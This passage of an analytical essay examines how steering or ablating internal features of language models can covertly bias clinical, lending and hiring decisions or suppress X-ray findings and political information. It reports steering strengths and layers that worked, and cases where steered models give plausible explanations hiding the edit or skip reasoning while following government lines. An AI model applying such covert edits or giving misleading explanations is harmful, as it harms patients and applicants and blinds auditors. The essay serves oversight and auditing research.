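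Prior convictions are a better test of the definitions, because almost everyone agrees that they have some predictive value. Risk tools rely on them heavily. Yet in American federal courts, prosecutors generally may not tell a jury about a defendant's past crimes to suggest that the defendant is the kind of person who would commit this one. The rule is meant to keep jurors from giving the record too much weight, or from convicting someone for being a bad person. It helps defendants with a record and prevents some convictions, probably including some of guilty people.

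Courts usually keep a defendant's criminal record from the jury, even though it is predictive, so that the jury considers only whether the defendant committed a particular act. There are exceptions, for instance when a past crime helps to prove motive or identity. This isn't evidence suppression. The judge applies published rules, both sides can argue about them, and a higher court can review the decision. After a conviction, the same judge can read the record when choosing a sentence, because the question has changed. If a model helped with both decisions, an engineer who ablated "criminal record" from it would be right to keep the record out of the verdict but wrong to remove it from sentencing.

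### A test for exclusions

These cases suggest asking whether the operator has disclosed the exclusion, whether the purpose of the decision justifies it, and whether the person affected can challenge it. The purpose separates legitimate exclusion from suppression. Without disclosure and a way to challenge the exclusion, outsiders have to trust the operator's account of the purpose. The same questions apply to an edit that increases a feature's influence.

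The jury rule easily meets these criteria. The manager at the invented lender, who secretly doubles the neighbourhood term, meets none of them. The engineer who accidentally damages the repayment feature can't disclose a side effect they haven't noticed, so disclosure has to include test results as well as the intention behind the edit.

The old kidney formula shows that disclosure can achieve little if people have no way to challenge a decision. The formula's race term was public, but a patient would have had to find out that it applied to them and then work out whom to blame. Who is to blame is still in dispute. Patients have proposed a class action against the organisation that runs the transplant network, accusing it of encouraging hospitals to use the adjustment. The organisation has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals calculated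 the scores, according to Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*.

One objection is that this test only moves the argument to who gets to define the purpose. A lender could say its purpose is to "maintain a stable portfolio" and use that to justify ignoring almost anything. I think the objection is partly right, in that no definition of fairness can avoid this problem, but the operator's definition of the purpose need not be final.

 

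Corbett-Davies and Goel discuss *Griggs v. Duke Power*, in which a company required a high school diploma for promotion, shutting out most of its Black employees. In 1971 the US Supreme Court found that the diploma had little to do with doing the job and ruled the requirement illegal, whatever the company's motive. Duke Power could not make the diploma relevant by saying it was, but a stated purpose gives a court or regulator something to check the exclusion against.

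That reply is weaker when people disagree about the purpose. The same lung reading can determine whether a veteran receives compensation and whether an applicant may fight fires, and no single formula is obviously right for both. The test can't settle that disagreement, but it entitles a rejected applicant to know what the number was meant to measure and to argue that this was the wrong thing to measure.

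## Evidence that internal control can make decisions more biased

The technical premises of the dual-use argument are that people can find the considerations that matter inside a model, and that changing them moves decisions in a direction the operator chooses. Researchers have tried this on political questions, clinical notes and mortgage applications. Each time they pushed a model's answers in the wrong direction, although some of the interventions were very large and few of the experiments measured a wider gap between groups.

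### An early test on a commercial model

In October 2024, Anthropic tested 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet, most of them related to social groups, discrimination or politics. The researchers multiplied each feature's direction by a factor between −20 and 20, added the result to the model's activations, and checked whether the model could still answer general-knowledge and biomedical questions. Its scores changed little when the factor was between −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range, which was much the same for all 29 features.

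To measure bias within that range, they used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. Many of the questions don't give enough information to answer them. For example, if the text doesn't say whether a young woman or her grandmother struggled with a computer, an unbiased model should answer that there isn't enough information.

Moving a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10%, although readers of the label might have expected it to fall. The age bias score rose more, by 13%. An anti-abortion feature raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50% over the same range, and a left-wing feature lowered it by 47%. The anti-abortion feature also raised anti-immigration answers by about 22%, while a feature for immigrants taking jobs from native workers raised them by only 4%.

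Someone misusing feature control could tolerate most of these surprises. The researchers learned what each feature did by running the evaluation, and anyone with access to the model could do the same and keep whichever feature shifted the answers as desired, whatever its label. Off-target effects would be more of a problem, because a lender that set out to disadvantage women might also disadvantage older applicants, giving an auditor a second chance to notice the bias.

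These figures somewhat overstate the amplification. They measure the change from −5 to 5, so they include the effect of undoing a downward push on the feature as well as the effect of turning it up from its normal level. The scores are also noisy because the researchers sampled only ten answers per question.

The safe range of steering strengths may also be narrower than it looks. In *Ghost Hunt*, an experiment on much smaller models, Harabor, Ye and colleagues found that multiple-choice tests can miss damage that steering does to written answers. A sample in Durmus (2024), *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, shows such damage at higher strengths. Asked to complete a sentence about a nurse, the model at a strength of 5 chose "she" and added that nursing has historically been a female field. At 12, its answer drifted off topic to the history of elementary school teaching.

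Claude 3 Sonnet only expressed opinions and answered quiz questions here, with no effect on anyone's treatment or loan. Later experiments are closer to real decisions because they use case files about individual people, and one also examines the reasons the model gives.

### A race feature in clinical notes

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, studied two small open models from Google, Gemma-2 2B and Gemma-2 9B. They took hospital discharge summaries from patients who gave their race as Black or white and ran them through each model and a public SAE for its middle layer. They recorded the highest strength each feature reached in each summary, then trained a simple classifier to predict the patient's race from these numbers.

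Only 4.3% of the summaries mention race, so the classifier couldn't depend on explicit mentions. In both models, the most predictive feature was one for African-American ethnicity. Given one summary from a Black patient and one from a white patient, this feature alone would rank the Black patient's summary higher 63% of the time in the smaller model and 72% of the time in the larger one, compared with 50% by chance.

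The feature responded to "Black" and "African-American", and to conditions that are relatively common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. It also responded to cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and altercations with the police. Ahsan and Wallace found a feature with similar associations in gpt-oss-20b, a larger open model from OpenAI.

Finding features for medical concepts took some care, because the published labels came from general text. One feature was labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in hospital notes it responded to replacement heart valves. Ahsan and Wallace had another language model relabel the features using clinical text. An operator in a specialised field would probably have to do the same, which is a modest obstacle.

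To see whether the race feature affected decisions, the researchers gave the models 500 summaries of hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The models had to state the patient's race, answer yes or no, and explain the answer. The researchers ran the test with and without steering, and repeated it with a feature for white patients.

| Result of steering | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B |
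|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of "yes" answers, Black feature turned up | +0.51 | +0.80 |
| Change in rate of "yes" answers, white feature turned up | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| Outputs that state the patient is Black, Black feature turned up | 100% | 78% |
| Outputs that state the patient is white, white feature turned up | 80% | 100% |

A rise of 0.80 means that the larger model classified at most 20% of the patients as a risk before the edit and at least 80% afterwards, even though the hospital notes were the same.

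Ahsan and Wallace chose the steering strength on a separate set of 100 notes, favouring settings that produced many "yes" answers while keeping the text fluent. The results are therefore closer to the maximum effect of this edit than to the effect of a typical edit. They are a fair estimate of the harm from deliberate misuse, since someone misusing the edit would tune its strength in the same way, but a poor estimate of accidental harm.

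The comparison with white patients is imperfect because the researchers had to take the white features from later layers. In the middle layers, features for "white" also responded to phrases like "white blood cell". The researchers used a much higher setting for the white feature in the larger model, 0.9 compared with 0.06, so weak steering probably doesn't explain the small effect there. But features at different layers can behave differently for reasons unrelated to race.

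It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from race itself. Turning up a feature that responds to gunshot wounds and incarceration may introduce the idea of violence directly. The natural control would be to write "African-American" into the note and ask about belligerence again. Ahsan and Wallace did write a race into the notes for other clinical questions, and the effects were much smaller, so steering may have added more than the information that the patient was Black. This would make little difference to the patient, because the hospital's model would still treat a race feature as a sign of danger.

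Evidence on where models store gender information is similar. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues found that gender information in three open models was concentrated in one type of component. They could reliably change it while the model ran, which altered the patients in generated case histories.

### Why amplifying may be easier than removing

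Ahsan and Wallace also tried to use the race features to reduce racial bias, with much less success. They asked the models whether a note suggested a particular condition, or whether a patient should receive pain medication. The test was paired, with a Black patient in one version of each case and a white patient in the other. All five combinations of task and model showed a statistically significant racial gap.

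The gap is measured in logits, the scores a model gives to possible answers before converting them into probabilities. A gap of 0.15 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to about 54%, and a gap of 0.51 would raise it to about 62%. The researchers then ablated every race-related feature they could find, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger one.

| Task | Model | Racial gap before ablation (logits) | Change in the model's lean toward "yes" or "no" after ablation |
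|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 0.15 | 0.8% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 0.18 | 1.1% |
| Pain medication | 2B | 0.17 | 0.01% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 0.51 | 2.9% |
| Pain medication | 9B | −0.20 | 0.3% |

(A positive gap means that the model leaned more toward "yes" for the Black patient. On pain medication, the smaller model therefore favoured Black patients and the larger one favoured white patients.)

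Ablation narrowed the gap slightly for fibroids and high blood pressure but didn't help with the other three. Extending it to five layers didn't help either. A plain instruction not to make assumptions based on race narrowed the gap significantly in four of the five cases, though for cocaine abuse it overcorrected and made the model more likely to say "yes" about white patients.

On an easier task, ablation worked better than the prompt. When the smaller model invented case histories of people who had abused cocaine, 88% of the people were Black. An anti-stereotype instruction reduced this to 64%, and ablating the race feature reduced it to 46%.

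Turning up a feature can swing 80% of answers even when removing it does little, partly because removing a feature (ablation) takes away only what it was already contributing. The largest contribution of any race feature in the clinical tasks was about 0.07 logits. Turning a feature up (steering) has no such limit. If the model responded in proportion, setting that feature to ten times its normal strength would add 0.63 logits, nine times as much as ablation could remove. Steering also works in notes where the feature is inactive and ablation has nothing to remove.

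The other part is redundancy, since one pathway is enough to add influence, but ablating one leaves any others in place. Ahsan and Wallace suspect that race is fairly localised in simple tasks and mixed in with clinical concepts in realistic ones. Attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge have a related problem. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that most of the methods it tested seem to hide the knowledge without removing it.

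I think this asymmetry is plausible but unproven, because the steering test counted changed answers about belligerence, while the ablation test measured small shifts in logits on different questions. Ablating more broadly can also work much better, as the hiring experiments in a later section show.

### Written reasons that leave out race

Each steered model had to explain its answer about belligerence. Ahsan and Wallace searched these explanations for words such as "African", "Black" and "racial" and found none. In one example, the unaltered model wrote that the note didn't mention race and that nothing in it suggested a risk. After steering, it gave the patient's race as African American and answered yes to the question about belligerence, explaining that the patient was stressed and anxious and took medication for a mental health condition.

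A nurse could easily accept that explanation, because nothing in it is absurd and race appears only where the prompt called for it, as if it were a routine detail. If the prompt hadn't called for it, the output might have contained no trace of the edit.

This evidence is limited in two ways. A keyword search would miss indirect references to race, and the models answered before they explained, so the explanations could not have contributed to the answers. A model that reasons at length before answering might or might not mention race more often. Still, the test is fair for the many deployed systems that ask for a decision with a short justification.

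Other work gives little reason to expect a model to explain a biased decision honestly. Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz, in *Probing Bias Formation in Medical LLMs through Activation Steering*, report that the medical model MedGemma-27B is prone to invent medically spurious reasons for a wrong answer when a user hints at that answer. Asking a model about its general attitudes may not reveal the bias either. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four open models while they filled in questionnaires about risk or performed risky tasks. Largely separate directions controlled the questionnaire answers and the behaviour, so someone could change what a model does without much change in what it reports about itself.

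### Mortgage decisions that looked fair

The clinical models were already somewhat biased before anyone steered them, so a model that passes a fairness test is a harder case for the dual-use argument. The draft paper *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) studies such a model in mortgage lending.

The researchers wrote 1,500 pairs of invented loan applications. Both applications in a pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county. They differed only in the applicant's name, which was typical of Black Americans in one and white Americans in the other. The main model was Gemma-3 12B, which has 48 layers. The researchers blocked every output except A for approve and B for deny.

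The model was fair by the usual standard, approving 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. The decisions differed in only 22 pairs, with 12 favouring the white name and 10 the Black name. The approval rate also rose with credit score, so the decisions weren't random.

Tripathy and Buckmann found that the model's internal activations did differ between Black and white names. They took the activations at the last token, just before the model answers, and subtracted the average for white names from the average for Black names. The length of this difference grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the final layer. They interpret this as the model amplifying and then suppressing a signal about race. The growth is less dramatic relative to the size of the activations, because the difference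 was only about 1% of that size at both layer 24 and layer 46.

The researchers then added multiples of the difference back into the activations for 100 pairs. The model had approved 32 of the white-name applications. When they shifted the activations for these 32 toward the Black average at layers 18 to 24, using 40 times the natural difference, nearly all of the approvals became denials. The same shift in early or late layers had little effect.

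Pushing Black-name applications toward the white average did much less, and no combination turned a significant number of denials into approvals. The asymmetry was reversed in Qwen2.5-14B, where decisions on Black-name applications were easier to change. Steering did not reliably reverse decisions in Llama-3.1-8B, because at the layers where it had any effect, the model mostly stopped favouring either A or B. An operator therefore couldn't assume that a push that works on one model will work on another, but would learn which way each model moves from an afternoon of testing.

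Tripathy and Buckmann used SAEs to look for race features in Gemma-3 at four layers and found none with a recognisable racial meaning. Subtracting averages did give them a direction they could use to influence the decision. The premise that people can locate a consideration therefore holds only loosely here.

They could also induce racial bias without steering, using prompts that never asked for it or a very small adapter.

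### Are such strong pushes realistic?

If the natural difference is 1% of the size of the activations, a push forty times as large is about 40% of their size. No ordinary application would produce a push that large, so the result doesn't suggest that Gemma-3 was close to discriminating on its own. But an operator can choose any strength, because it is just a number in the code.

A more serious concern is that a push that large may no longer have anything to do with race. It might instead disturb the model in a way that favours the answer "B". Because the researchers blocked all outputs except the permitted answers, even a badly disrupted model would have produced what looked like a decision.

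Tripathy and Buckmann tested this with placebos, which were difference vectors built from pairs of names within the same racial group. The placebos reversed far fewer approvals, but they were also much shorter. Multiplying a shorter vector by 40 gives a weaker push, so the placebos would probably have reversed fewer decisions even if race were irrelevant. Rescaling them to the same length, or using random directions of that length, would have been a better control.

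The difference in results between the two groups is some evidence against a pure disturbance, because pushes in opposite directions had such different effects. But it doesn't establish that the direction represents "race" at that strength, rather than something else along the same line. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) shows that adding a single vector at four different strengths steered a model toward four different tasks.

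In a further experiment, the researchers took the difference from layer 46, multiplied it by 10 and added it at layer 24, which turned all 32 approvals into denials. Ten times the layer 46 difference could easily be a bigger push than forty times the layer 24 difference, because the layer 46 difference is much longer. The sample is also small, so each of the 32 applications accounts for about three percentage points.

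### Hiring and deliberate attacks

A similar experiment on hiring used a direction unrelated to race. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) computed an "expertise" direction by subtracting the average activations for sentences like "I'm just starting to learn about this topic" from those for sentences that signal years of study. They added or subtracted this direction while three models assessed 111 CVs for an IT job.

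| Model | Hired, pushed toward novice | Hired, unaltered | Hired, pushed toward expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3 8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

The unaltered models hired every demographic group at about the same rate, so an operator could again have started from a system that passed a basic fairness check. The candidates Llama-3 rejected often scored higher on the expertise direction than those it hired, yet pushing down along that direction more than halved its hiring rate. This edit also worked without matching how the model normally made decisions.

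Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Out, Bias In*, set out to bias diffusion language models, which write by filling in blanks over many passes. They used BBQ questions where the right answer is that there isn't enough information, and tried to make the model name a chosen group instead. The unaltered LLaDA-8B chose Black people 1.8 percentage points more often than the other group in the question. Ordinary steering at a fixed strength raised this gap to at most 4.6 points. An adaptive form of steering raised it to 16.7 points after about 40 minutes on one graphics processor.

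The attack was unreliable. It shifted answers about older people by 37 points, but the researchers did not count it as a success when the targets were Asian, Latino or white people, because too many of the outputs were unusable. Even in the main test, 7.8% of the outputs were invalid, compared with none from the unaltered model. The gap also depended on the order of the options. It was 39.5 points when the target group was listed first, but averaged only 5.3 points when the group was second or third.

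### From test cases to real decisions

The studies of clinical notes and mortgages both support the claim that an operator can move decisions in a chosen direction, but neither quite demonstrates bias amplification, because neither measured a wider gap between groups. Ahsan and Wallace increased the Black feature on every note, whatever the patient's race, and "yes" answers became more common overall. Tripathy and Buckmann pushed white-name applications toward the Black average. A lender that applied this edit to all applicants would presumably reject nearly everyone, so it would be an impractical way to discriminate.

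To disadvantage one group, an operator would have to steer only some of the cases or multiply a feature that is already stronger in that group, like the doubled neighbourhood term at the invented lender. Multiplication looks feasible because the mortgage model's activations differed between groups, but the difference was tiny and nobody tried it in these experiments. The closest evidence that internal control can disadvantage one group comes from the attack by Hashmi and colleagues, who compared one group with another. But they used quiz questions, which came with no file of relevant facts that might have counteracted the attack.

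The age and size of the models tested are another reason for caution. Claude 3 Sonnet dates from 2024, and the open models in the clinical, mortgage and hiring studies have between 2 and 14 billion weights, far fewer than leading commercial systems. Larger models may not be much better protected, since Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, tested hundreds of concepts and found newer, larger models easier to steer. A UC San Diego press release about their method says it can also increase political bias. But the ease of steering a model on a concept doesn't show that it would make biased decisions about people, which would have to be tested directly.

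The decisions were simulated as well. A real lender would have income checks, a conventional credit score and perhaps a human underwriter, and Tripathy and Buckmann note that it is not yet standard to use language models alone to assess credit risk. An edit that reverses a model's one-word answer might have much less influence when the model is one input among several.

There appears to be no publicly documented case of anyone using steering to bias a deployed decision system, and the attacker in the study by Hashmi and colleagues is hypothetical. This is only weak evidence that the practice is rare, because outsiders would be unlikely to notice it. A rejected borrower, for example, sees only the decision and perhaps a plausible explanation. So far, deliberate biasing has been demonstrated in small models, but whether it would work in the systems that lenders and hospitals use is an open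 question.

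## Evidence that internal control can suppress information

A lender's model can also reject a good applicant by ignoring a repaid debt. Researchers have used internal control to make models omit information, mostly findings in X-ray reports and answers to political questions. An operator can clearly make a model avoid a topic, but there is much less evidence that an operator can remove one fact from a decision without affecting the rest of it.

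### Three ways for a fact to go missing

Suppose an applicant's file records a repaid debt, and the lender's model denies the loan in a letter that doesn't mention the debt. The applicant could get the same letter for three different reasons. The model may have missed the record, perhaps because it misread a scanned page. It may have read the record but given it no weight. Or it may have counted the record in the applicant's favour, denied the loan for other reasons, and left the record out of its explanation.

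Two tests together can distinguish these cases. The first uses a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a fact from a model's activations. The second is a paired test on two copies of the file, one with the record deleted.

| What the model does with the repaid debt | Can a probe find it in the activations? | Does the score change without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never registers it | No | No |
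| Registers it but gives it no weight | Yes | No |
| Weighs it but does not report it | Yes | Yes |

An auditor should compare scores as well as decisions, because a fact can affect the score without changing the decision. The first two rows are cases of evidence suppression if the fact should have counted. In the third row, the decision may be sound, but the explanation misleads anyone who relies on it.

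Probes are easy to misread. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) trained probes on 48 prompts to separate politically sensitive questions from ordinary ones. The probes separated these prompts perfectly, even when Frank assigned the labels at random, because each prompt came with thousands of activations and a classifier can always find some pattern in them that fits the labels. On prompts held back from training, probes trained on random labels were about 50% accurate, and those trained on the true labels were 73% to 100% accurate. Only the held-back result is evidence that the model represents political sensitivity.

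Even a sound probe doesn't show that the model uses the fact it detects. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical questions, found no correlation between a probe's confidence about a case and how much steering affected the answer.

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) looked for information that a model represents internally but doesn't act on. They gave 400 patient cases to Qwen2.5-7B, including 144 that physicians had judged hazardous. Given one hazardous and one harmless case, a probe of the model's activations ranked the hazardous one higher 98.2% of the time. In its written answers, the model flagged only 45% of the hazards, or 73% under a more generous reading of its wording.

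The probe's score may overstate how well the model recognises hazards. Physicians wrote half of the cases, including 132 of the hazardous ones, while the other half were real patient messages and mostly harmless. A probe that detected only a case's source would score about 83%. Still, some of the gap is probably real, and it can also appear in plain text. In an oncology test reported in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), models named the right next step in their reasoning but didn't follow it in their decision on 3.1% to 9.1% of items. Nobody had edited these models, so an auditor who finds that a model ignored a fact can't assume that someone suppressed it.

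The best evidence of a model considering facts that it doesn't report comes from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked it in Mandarin about 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored. On 72 of them (11%), the reasoning used key words from the topic but the answer used none. This never happened on 20 harmless topics, but even if the true rate for such topics were also 11%, a sample that small would show no cases about one time in ten. Mentioning a fact in the reasoning also doesn't prove that the model weighed it. Showing that would take a paired test.

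### Removing findings from X-ray reports

MAIRA-2 is a Microsoft model that drafts the findings section of a radiology report from chest X-rays and, where available, the patient's previous report. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16,384 features on the model's middle layer. They checked how well each feature's automatic label predicted when that feature was active. Only 288 labels (1.8%) scored above 0.75 out of 1, and 46% scored below 0.5, no better than guessing.

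The researchers steered 67 features, one at a time, on 7,906 X-ray studies, turning each one up to introduce or emphasise a finding and down to remove it. GPT-4o then compared each steered report with the original and scored, from 0 to 1, how much the intended finding had changed (on-target) and how much everything else had changed (off-target). Any score above 0.1 counted as a change. The researchers had searched for features likely to steer well, so their results are closer to a best case than an average one.

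Even so, the most precise feature made the intended change and no other in 11.3% of reports. A feature for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) made the intended change along with unintended ones in 27.4%. The features for rib fractures and scoliosis changed more than half of the reports in unintended ways and almost none in the intended way. Across all features, about 35% of reports didn't change.

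The 11.3% figure comes from turning features up, but it is relevant to suppression because the feature here represents clear lungs. One original report described a new opacity (a pale patch on the image) in the right lung as concerning for pneumonia. After steering, the report described the lungs as clear, and its other findings were unchanged. It scored 1.0 on-target and 0.0 off-target.

Some of the 11.3% of reports may already have described healthy lungs, with the edit changing only the emphasis, so the share that lost a finding could be lower. But the share could be higher among patients who did have something wrong, since the total includes healthy patients with no finding to remove. Bouzid and colleagues chart the results of turning features down but don't state the rates. They report that features that worked well in one direction usually worked well in the other.

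In one example report, subtracting a feature for congestion and related findings removed a growing effusion, congested blood vessels and an enlarged heart, and replaced them with a sentence saying that the lungs otherwise looked unchanged. This edit scored 1.0 on-target and only 0.1 off-target. In another report, subtracting a feature for collapsed lung tissue removed that finding, but also removed an effusion and added a false statement that a drainage tube was no longer visible.

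### What an omission would mean for a patient

Suppose the patient with the opacity had come to an emergency department with a cough and a fever. A doctor who reads that the lungs are clear might suspect a virus and send the patient home without antibiotics. If the opacity is pneumonia, the patient may come back much sicker. If it is a tumour, its diagnosis could be delayed for months, because nobody would order the follow-up X-ray that might have revealed it.

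The error could also carry over into later reports. MAIRA-2 can take the previous report as input, so "clear lungs" would become the baseline for the next X-ray. An opacity that had been there for a year might then look new, and a doctor would want to know its age.

A radiologist could catch the omission by comparing the draft with the images, which is the main protection in practice. But a missing finding, unlike an invented one, gives the radiologist nothing specific to look for, and the steered report reads like any other normal report.

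Bouzid and colleagues suggest a benign use for the same control, making the model omit conditions it detects unreliably. That could be reasonable if the report stated that the model had not assessed those conditions. Otherwise, many doctors would take the omission to mean that the patient doesn't have them.

The experiment doesn't establish whether the edit overwrote the information about the opacity or left it in the activations. A probe on the later layers could help settle this. Switching off the edit restores the finding in either case, but a monitor that reads the edited activations could raise an alarm only if they still contained the information.

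### Switching off political topics

Political questions give stronger results, probably because many models already have a trained habit of refusing. An operator only has to trigger it.

Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, found a direction that separates activations before a refusal from activations before an ordinary answer. They pushed eight open models toward refusal on harmless instructions, which the models had refused at most 3% of the time. The average probability of refusal rose to 93% or more in six models, and to 47% and 69% in the other two. This is a blunt form of suppression, because the model stops answering almost everything. Pushing the other way made refusals rarer.

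They also found a more selective behavior in three models that DeepSeek made by training smaller Qwen models on DeepSeek-R1's output. These models normally reason before they answer, but on topics sensitive in China they often left the reasoning section empty.

| Model size (weights) | Skipped reasoning, sensitive topics | Skipped reasoning, harmful requests | Skipped reasoning, harmless requests | Refused, sensitive topics |
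|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 60% | 2% | 3% | 25% |
| 7 billion | 75% | 5% | 2% | 32% |
| 32 billion | 75% | 3% | 2% | 44% |

The models skipped their reasoning in nearly every refusal on a sensitive topic. But on 33% to 44% of the sensitive prompts, depending on the model, they skipped it without refusing, and their answers often followed the Chinese government's position. A user would see a fluent answer and have no particular reason to think anything was missing.

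Cyberey and Evans found a direction for this behaviour in the 7-billion-weight model and used it to make the model skip or resume its reasoning. With its reasoning restored, the model's answer contained information that had been in the model already: reasons why the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown is a taboo subject, including government censorship.

Another example is harder to interpret. Asked about Taiwan's independence, the unsteered model kept to Beijing's position. Moderate steering made it acknowledge that the matter is complicated, and stronger steering made it call Taiwan an independent nation. These answers can't all be the model's hidden view. Steering can uncover withheld facts, but it can also give a model a new opinion, so someone has to check the uncovered facts against outside sources.

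In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) mainly aimed to stop a much larger model, the 80-billion-weight Qwen3-Next, from refusing political questions. The model refused 92% of a set of sensitive questions about China, but they found that it still contained substantial knowledge of these subjects, including several points of view. They also write that the method could "suppress all political discussion" for applications that need it.

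They tested this on questions about politics around the world, such as whether Britain's National Health Service is collapsing. The unsteered model refused 25% of them. Steering raised the refusal rate to nearly 50% with little effect on 100 general prompts, and to 72% with a modest rise in refusals of those prompts. When they aimed for 100%, the model also refused most of the general prompts and became largely unusable. "All political discussion" is therefore an overstatement, at least for a usable model, but refusing 72% of political questions would still keep a good deal of information from the public.

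Their count of refusals includes evasive answers, changes of subject and government talking points as well as plain refusals. They didn't measure the accuracy of the remaining answers. A model that answers 28% of political questions might answer those fully or leave out the awkward parts, and the refusal rate would be the same.

### What deployed models leave out, and why

Measurements from 2026 show political omission in models that people use. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked ten models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They changed only the city names and the word for the government, so that the same request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse the Chinese version. They were also more sensitive to whether a request involved organising people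 than to whether it criticised the government, and this held even for rallies supporting the government.

A broader comparison was inconclusive. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones. But when the researchers shuffled the labels "Chinese" and "American" among the models, 24% of the arrangements gave a difference at least as large. The difference disappeared when they excluded two American models.

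An auditor who counts only refusals can also record an improvement while a model's answers become more slanted. In one model family Frank studied, refusals fell from 25% to zero over three generations, while the answers reached the top of a scale measuring slant toward the Chinese government. A single AI judge scored the answers, and AI judges agreed with a human only 54% to 57% of the time on a related task, so the size of the change is uncertain.

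Training seems to be the main cause of this suppression. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, found that Qwen3 models often state falsehoods about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly. The models therefore have the knowledge, and because the weights are public, a filter on the company's servers can't explain the falsehoods. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers took the version of Qwen2.5 that had not yet been trained to follow instructions and adjusted it to match the finished model's activations on harmless text. The match held on other subjects but failed on politically sensitive questions about China. A pair of Llama-2 models showed no such failure. This fits a change made late in training, though it doesn't show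 that anyone intended it.

Filters account for some cases. When Qiu and colleagues tested DeepSeek's service, it returned an error message for four topics and a blank for eight more. In *Position*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) discuss how censors could use the methods that developers use to make models safe. They recount that journalists watched the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. They also describe a reported requirement that Chinese providers prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions their models must decline. Providers can also shape answers through hidden instructions in the prompt.

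No public evidence suggests that any provider uses steering for this purpose. The deployed cases support the premise that some organisations have a motive to suppress information, but those organisations seem to have suppressed it without using interpretability.

### From a topic to a single fact

A lender that wanted to ignore good repayment records would need a model whose scores stop responding to repayment history, still respond to income, and come with explanations that look normal. It would gain nothing from a model that refuses to discuss repayment records. None of the studies of X-rays or political questions measured these three properties together.

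The closest example is Templeton and colleagues' code-error edit, which made Claude 3 Sonnet disregard a misspelled variable. The edit suppressed a single fact, but the short program contained no competing considerations.

Experiments by Basu and colleagues suggest caution in interpreting such results. They tested a second model, Steerling-8B, which developers had built around 33,732 labelled medical concepts. When they switched off the 20 concepts most closely tied to each kind of hazard, the model missed 25 of the 47 physician-written hazards it had previously caught. It missed 29 when they switched off random concepts instead, so the misses can't be attributed to losing the hazard concepts in particular. In Qwen2.5-7B, they tried to make the model flag more hazards by raising 20 SAE features at one layer, but no decisions changed. Their SAE was crude, with 1,455 features active on a typical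 token, so better tools might have more effect.

Single facts may be harder to suppress than topics. Training has given many models a general way to refuse, but it is unlikely to have given them a feature specific to one applicant's repaid debt. The same fact may also appear in several parts of a file, and the direction that represents it in the model may overlap with those of other facts that the operator wants to keep.

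But a lender misusing the control would only need good records to count for less on average. Evidence is also scarce partly because most of these experiments aimed to correct models or make them more open. A direct test would add decisive evidence to a file and check whether the edited model responds to it.

Accidental suppression already has better support. When Bouzid and colleagues turned down a feature for pacemakers, one report still mentioned the pacemaker but no longer mentioned calcium deposits in the aorta. A hospital that steered its model only to change how it describes implants could lose findings in the same way, and its staff would have no reason to check for missing ones.

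## The same control used to reduce bias, and its side effects

Employers, lenders and hospitals that gave up control over a model's internal features because of these risks would also lose a promising way to make its decisions fairer. The best evidence for this benefit comes from the hiring experiments by Karvonen and Marks.

### Hiring with realistic details

Karvonen and Marks gave several models 111 real CVs from people in IT and changed only the names and pronouns, so that each CV seemed to come from a Black or a white candidate, or from a man or a woman. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short legal reminder to a long statement of hiring principles. The instructions seemed to work in simple prompts, where all four open models chose Black and white candidates for interviews at rates within about 2 percentage points of each other.

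The researchers then added realistic details, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description in the prompt, the gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black candidates. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in the study was 12 points, or 15 with the least effective anti-bias instruction. Every gap favoured Black candidates over white ones or women over men.

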